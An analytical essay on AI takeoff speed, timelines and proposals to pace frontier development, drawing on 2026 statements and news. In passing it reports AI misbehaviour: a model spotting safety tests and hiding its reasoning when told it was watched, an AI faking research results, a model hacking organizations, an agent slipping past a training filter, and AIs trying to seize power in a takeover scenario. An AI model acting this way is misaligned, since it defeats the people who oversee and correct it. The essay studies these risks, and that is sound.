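A fast takeoff can make a short lead decisive. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. If progress ran at ten times its usual speed, a three-month lead would be equivalent to a 30-month lead at the usual speed.

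Governments would struggle to act in time in either of the fast columns. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) follows an earlier set developed in 2023 and published in April 2025. A one-year takeoff could have started and finished between the development and publication of that earlier set.

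### Sixteen safety reviews or fewer than two

Amodei notes in his essay that AI took only four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Suppose a safety review takes three months and each review builds on the last. A company could then finish sixteen reviews in those four years. If AI improved ten times as fast, the same progress would take 4.8 months, and the company would finish one review and a little over half of the next.

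One reply is that AI would speed up safety research as well. If each review also ran ten times as fast, it would take about nine days, and the company could still do sixteen reviews. Some safety work already benefits in this way. Mathur reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Amodei thinks this number is typical of what AI-driven searches are finding across the industry.

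But if one month of each review can't be shortened and the other two shrink to about six days in total, each review takes 1.2 months and only four fit into the takeoff. That is a quarter as many as would fit if the whole review could be sped up.

Several parts of safety work would be hard to shorten. Experiments on large models need chips, and safety researchers compete for them with the people making the models more capable. Some failures appear only after real users have used a system for weeks. Protecting a data center against spies requires construction and staff checks. Legislatures and foreign governments can negotiate only as fast as the people involved.

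Deciding whether to trust the results is probably the slowest part. A company that lets an AI make this decision must already trust that AI. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes safety tests in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell around half the time that it was being tested. When the testers told Astra that somebody was reading its reasoning, it wrote down much less of that reasoning. Running those tests ten times as fast would not make good behavior in them easier to interpret.

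Christiano's hopes depend heavily on automated safety research. As Patel summarizes his view, better graders and fixes for reward hacking should help for the next few generations of models, but no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control a superintelligence. Christiano hopes that AI systems will find the solution during the intelligence explosion. People would then have very little time to check the research, even though their control of a superintelligence would depend on it.

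### Whether a slow takeoff is safer

A slow takeoff gives people more warnings and more chances to act on them. Developers can try a safety method on one model and improve it before building a much stronger one, and governments can learn from accidents that don't kill everybody.

People may fail to act on the warnings, however. *Pick Your Poison*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast with Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that the more careful OpenAI was, the more frightening the Hugging Face attack is, because recklessness is easier to fix. Mowshowitz was grateful to see the problem while it was still easy to prevent, but acknowledged that OpenAI's carelessness gives people an excuse to dismiss it.

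A slow takeoff also lets more developers build dangerous systems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three companies reach takeover-capable AI in a fast takeoff, and each company's AI has a 10% chance of trying to seize power. If the chances are independent, there is a 27% chance that at least one tries. In a slow takeoff, the extra time might cut each AI's chance to 5%, but if ten companies get there, the chance that at least one tries rises to 40%. Each AI's chance would have to fall to about 3% to keep the overall chance at 27%. The real chances are correlated because companies use similar training methods, so the number of developers matters less than in this example.

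The danger from gradual dependence on AI is harder to calculate. People may not see any particular year as the time to stop, and by the time the evidence of danger is convincing, switching the systems off could itself cause a disaster.

Kokotajlo has argued that a slow takeoff can still give one company or country decisive power over everyone else, because even a slow takeoff is much faster than ordinary technological progress. If technology advances ten times as fast as it used to, a project two years ahead has what would once have been a twenty-year lead. An army with weapons twenty years better than its enemy's has an enormous advantage, even without a sudden jump in technology. People who prefer a slow takeoff often assume that it would at least prevent this kind of dominance.

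The argument depends on the leader keeping its two-year lead. The AI Futures Project found that the leading company was at most two months ahead of its rivals at the end of 2025. Even at ten times the usual speed, two months would equal only 20 months of ordinary progress, and spies or departing employees could reduce the lead further. One country might keep a larger lead over another by restricting chip exports and guarding its research.

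On balance, a slow takeoff seems safer, provided people use the extra time. This is mainly because they could respond to extra competitors and growing dependence on AI as these develop, whereas a fast takeoff may leave no time to respond to anything.

### Preparing for the likeliest future or the most tractable one

A researcher who has settled on probabilities for the four combinations might simply prepare for the likeliest. But a scenario can be likely and still leave an extra researcher with little to do. A better rule is

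value of work = probability of the scenario × how much the work lowers the risk in it

Suppose short timelines have a probability of 40% and long ones 60%. A small team could lower the risk of takeover by 0.3 percentage points if timelines are short, because few other people will have time to join in. If timelines are long, thousands of researchers will work on the same problem later, so the team's early start lowers the risk by only 0.1 points. Weighted by probability, preparing for short timelines lowers the risk by 0.12 points and preparing for long ones by 0.06, so the team should prepare for short timelines even though they are less likely. But if the team has too little time to lower the risk by more than 0.1 points under short timelines, the weighted reduction falls from 0.12 to 0.04 points, and the team should prepare for long timelines instead.

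Another reason to give short timelines extra weight is that people who prepare for 2028 can switch to longer projects in 2029 if nothing happens, while people who prepare for 2040 can't get the lost years back if AI research is automated in 2027. However, slow investments, such as teaching new researchers or developing new theory, pay off only if people start them early. A movement that kept announcing emergencies that didn't arrive would also lose the public's trust.

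The rule is easy to misuse because nobody can measure how much a project lowers the risk. A researcher may unconsciously choose assumptions that make a favorite project look decisive. If the project helps only when four assumptions are all true, and each independently has a 50% chance of being true, the project has about a 6% chance of helping.

The field should probably split its effort across problems, since the hundredth person working on one usually adds less than the first. Individuals can then choose partly by skill. An experienced security engineer can do a lot before 2028, while a first-year student may be more useful if timelines are long.

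### Christiano's case for slowing now

In the debate about slowing AI, people now say "pacing" at least as often as "pausing". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers within a jurisdiction build AI above a specified capability level. The word became common after an open letter in July 2026, which Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces in full. The letter had 1,224 signatures from employees of leading AI companies at first, and later more than 1,300. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

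Christiano goes further and wants companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can secure their model weights and research secrets. He considers a company that is halfway through an intelligence explosion and delays its next model because its current ones have started to behave dangerously. If its security is weak, a foreign government (Patel's example is China) could steal the weights or the techniques for making them, and might not delay. The company would then have to choose between continuing with models it doesn't trust and letting somebody else continue with them.

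Companies have to build good security before they need to slow down, because they may not have time to build it during an intelligence explosion. Christiano also worries that risk assessment is too immature for anybody to notice in time that things are going wrong. He wants to slow down now, partly to make a later slowdown possible. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he calls for transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination, starting immediately.

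One argument for saving the slowdown for later is that a month's delay may achieve more then. If AI made safety research five times as productive, a month of delay would achieve as much as five months today. Researchers could also study the systems that worried them, and governments might find it easier to agree on a slowdown once everybody could see how powerful AI had become. But a company that plans to stop at the last safe moment has to recognize that moment, which is also when it will be under the most pressure to continue.

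A pause in algorithms alone could also make takeoff faster once it ends, because computing capacity would keep growing. If capacity kept doubling every seven months, it would more than triple during a year-long pause. This is a strong objection to a pause with no plan for using the time, but a weaker one to Christiano's proposal, under which the pause ends when companies meet a security standard.

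### What Kokotajlo and Erdil would do

In Patel's November discussion, Erdil thought it was too early to pause. The episode's subtitle gives a reason for waiting: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." Erdil thinks an intelligence explosion before 2029 is unlikely, so on his view a pause in 2026 would most likely use up political goodwill years before anyone needed it. Kokotajlo thinks an explosion by then is more likely than not, so he has much less reason to wait.

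They also discussed whether misalignment itself would slow recursive self-improvement. An AI that fakes its results is a poor researcher, and a company might have to fix this problem before it could fully automate research, which could provide some extra time. But the company would need to remove only the misbehavior that hurt the research, and an AI could do excellent research while pursuing its own goals.

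The two men agreed that the US should stop antagonizing China if a global treaty will eventually be necessary. This advice is useful whether the treaty is needed in 2027 or 2037.

Kokotajlo's preferred treaty appears in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario about what its authors think governments should do. In the scenario, the US and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Ten years would allow forty of the three-month reviews in the earlier example. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez in a July 2026 interview that the plan, called Plan A, is a proposal and not a prediction (summarized in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

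The plan's weakest point is getting two rival governments to agree and then to believe each other. In *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Shapira interviewed the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who advise governments on AI risk and had consulted arms-control negotiators. They say a treaty has no chance because the US Senate would have to ratify it. They expect the two presidents to make a deal directly, but only after a rogue AI has killed many people, for example by cutting off power to 93 million people for a month. Even then, the US couldn't yet verify that China had stopped.

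In *AI 2040*, the international agreement comes before serious domestic regulation. The AI Futures Project later wrote that it might be better to start with domestic regulation, since one government could act without waiting for the other. Domestic rules would also show foreign governments what the US was willing to accept.

### Amodei's two essays

In September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes the three stages of Amodei's proposal. Independent evaluators would first work inside AI companies, then companies in democratic countries would coordinate, and eventually countries including China would coordinate to some extent. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who lead OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind, supported the idea. President Trump rejected it, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese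 newspaper *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back China's AI.

Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, limits on recursive self-improvement, and controls on the overall pace. The law would let regulators block a model's training or internal use as well as its release. This matters for takeover because a dangerous model could do harm before its release.

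The limit on self-improvement is the part most closely tied to takeoff forecasts. According to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, Amodei suggested that companies initially wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop a stronger one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait.

These waits set a minimum generation time, which Ord showed is enough to prevent infinite growth by a fixed date. If each model had to wait before working on the next, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait six and a 90-day wait four. If each generation doubled software efficiency, 26 generations would multiply it by 67 million, while four to six would multiply it by 16 to 64. A 14-day wait would therefore give researchers time to look at a new model but hardly limit takeoff. Even the longer waits could fail to limit it if companies made bigger improvements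 in each generation or counted a major change as a small update to an old model.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz liked the principles but doubted they would constrain a company that wanted to get around them. He thought such a company could write a risk report that looked good and revealed little. He also said the companies had not given embedded evaluators the full employee-like access they had promised, because they wanted to protect their intellectual property.

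Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. Amodei rejects both a ban and a full pause. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes him calling a stop "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but Mowshowitz found no explanation of how the company would find out.

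### The case against slowing

The most direct harm from slowing down is the loss of whatever good AI would have done in the meantime. *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, by Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a US policy group, mentions new cures and cheap robot labor. If AI would have cured a common cancer, many people would die because of an 18-month delay. Less is lost if companies only stop developing stronger models, because people can keep using the ones they have.

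A slowdown could also entrench the companies that are already ahead. In Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*, Aidan Gomez, who founded the smaller AI company Cohere, asks why a few dominant firms should set safety standards for the whole world. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, says that companies that want to slow down don't need anyone's permission. That is true of a single company, but rivals that agreed to slow down together might break competition law, so Amodei wants a legal waiver. Before Amodei's essays, *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper on the website of the research organization GovAI, proposed that developers pause together when one of them discovers a sufficiently dangerous capability.

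Regulators would also need to measure what they were slowing. The AI writer Nathan Lambert argues in *ModelTalk* (Schneider) that nobody can measure the frontier. OpenAI has since suggested tracking its base models' perplexity, according to Mowshowitz. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so it can show progress in early training. It would be less useful for detecting a model that had become dangerous through later training on hacking or research.

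The objection that persuades most politicians is that China wouldn't slow down. This is a good reason for the US not to stop for ten years on its own, but a much weaker reason to reject a pause to improve security, since China may steal the work of an American company that races ahead without protecting its model weights.

Fist and Khan aren't sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks, and they worry that a government would do it badly. But they want the US to prepare now, because the kind of pacing they prefer would be impossible without preparation. Under that approach, companies would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into safety and wider use of existing AI once automated research passed a danger threshold.

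### Which slowdowns happened in 2026

Companies did slow some of their work in 2026, usually after something had gone wrong.

| Company and date | What it slowed | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's skill at hacking |
| Anthropic, August | Outside hacking evaluations, and riskier training for several weeks | Apparently the discovery that Claude had hacked three organizations |
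| Meta, by mid-September | Launch of its Muse model | Safety and security concerns |
| OpenAI, late September | Training of its most capable models | An agent got past an internet filter during training |
| OpenAI, 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorized limits |
| Anthropic, 30 November | Training of its next model, from November to January | A precaution, with no incident |

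OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra*. The Press Trust of India reported the cause of the company's late-September pause, and ETV Bharat reported Meta's delay.

Anthropic's November delay is the closest to what Christiano asked for. The company is using at least six weeks to protect its weights and improve its models' alignment, and has moved more than 100 additional employees to this work. According to IANS, Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. But smaller research projects are continuing, so it hasn't paused algorithmic progress. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, six weeks of progress now equals about twelve weeks at the old pace.

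The other pauses show the limits of relying on companies. OpenAI stopped its biggest training run, which was expensive, but Rodriguez says it later released Astra even though testers had told the company they couldn't determine whether the model was safe. She also notes that OpenAI's safety framework allows it to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* compares this pressure to Boeing's race to catch up with Airbus, which led Boeing to hide the limitations of the 737 Max.

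Anthropic could afford its delay better than most companies because it had raised $81 billion in a share sale eleven days earlier. *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* (Shapira, 2026) lists a September piece by Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, titled "You can't do safety from second place". If every leading company believes that, each will slow down only as much as its lead allows.

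### Choosing work that survives a wrong forecast

A planner who can't tell which combination of timeline and takeoff speed is coming can look for work that would help in several of them. The European think tank CFG applies this approach to five scenarios built on two variables, including whether automated research makes capability grow rapidly. In his newsletter, Clark draws a similar lesson from a RAND strategy for the US, but adds that keeping options open is still expensive.

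Fist, Khan and colleagues give a practical test for policies in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. A policy should target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and have few downsides if automated research turns out to be harmless. It also shouldn't put careful companies and countries at a disadvantage or create a regulator that is easy to misuse. Their recommendations include more transparency about automated research, better-informed government staff and technology for verifying agreements. Verification is the most doubtful of these if timelines are short, because the technology may not be ready, though even a partial version would help negotiators.

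Safety work that depends on one combination of timeline and takeoff speed can still be worthwhile. Christiano's Alignment Research Center is developing a theoretical backup plan in case today's alignment methods fail completely. This work best suits a long timeline with a fast takeoff, when researchers have years to think but little chance to learn by trial and error. It would become useful sooner if AI could finish the theory and humans could check it.

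| Safety work | Where it pays off | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Securing weights and research secrets | All four combinations | A developer can't safely slow down if others can steal its work |
| Giving outside evaluators real access | All four combinations | Governments need to know whether takeoff has begun |
| Detecting cheating and hidden goals | All four combinations | Automated safety research is useful only if people can trust it |
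| Developing ways to verify agreements | All four combinations, least in short and fast | Rivals need proof that others have slowed too |
| Practicing how to isolate or shut down AI | All four combinations | Officials may have to act quickly even after years of warning |
| Preparing today's models to do safety research in the first weeks of takeoff | Mainly short timeline, fast takeoff | Later models may work differently, and a slow takeoff leaves time to prepare |
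| Writing temporary laws for today's leading companies | Mainly short timeline, slow takeoff | A fast takeoff may outrun the law, and other companies may lead later |
| Developing alignment theory that must work the first time | Mainly long timeline, fast takeoff | The theory takes years, and a slow takeoff allows trial and error |
| Building an international agency that learns from its mistakes | Mainly long timeline, slow takeoff | The agency needs years to form and more years to improve |
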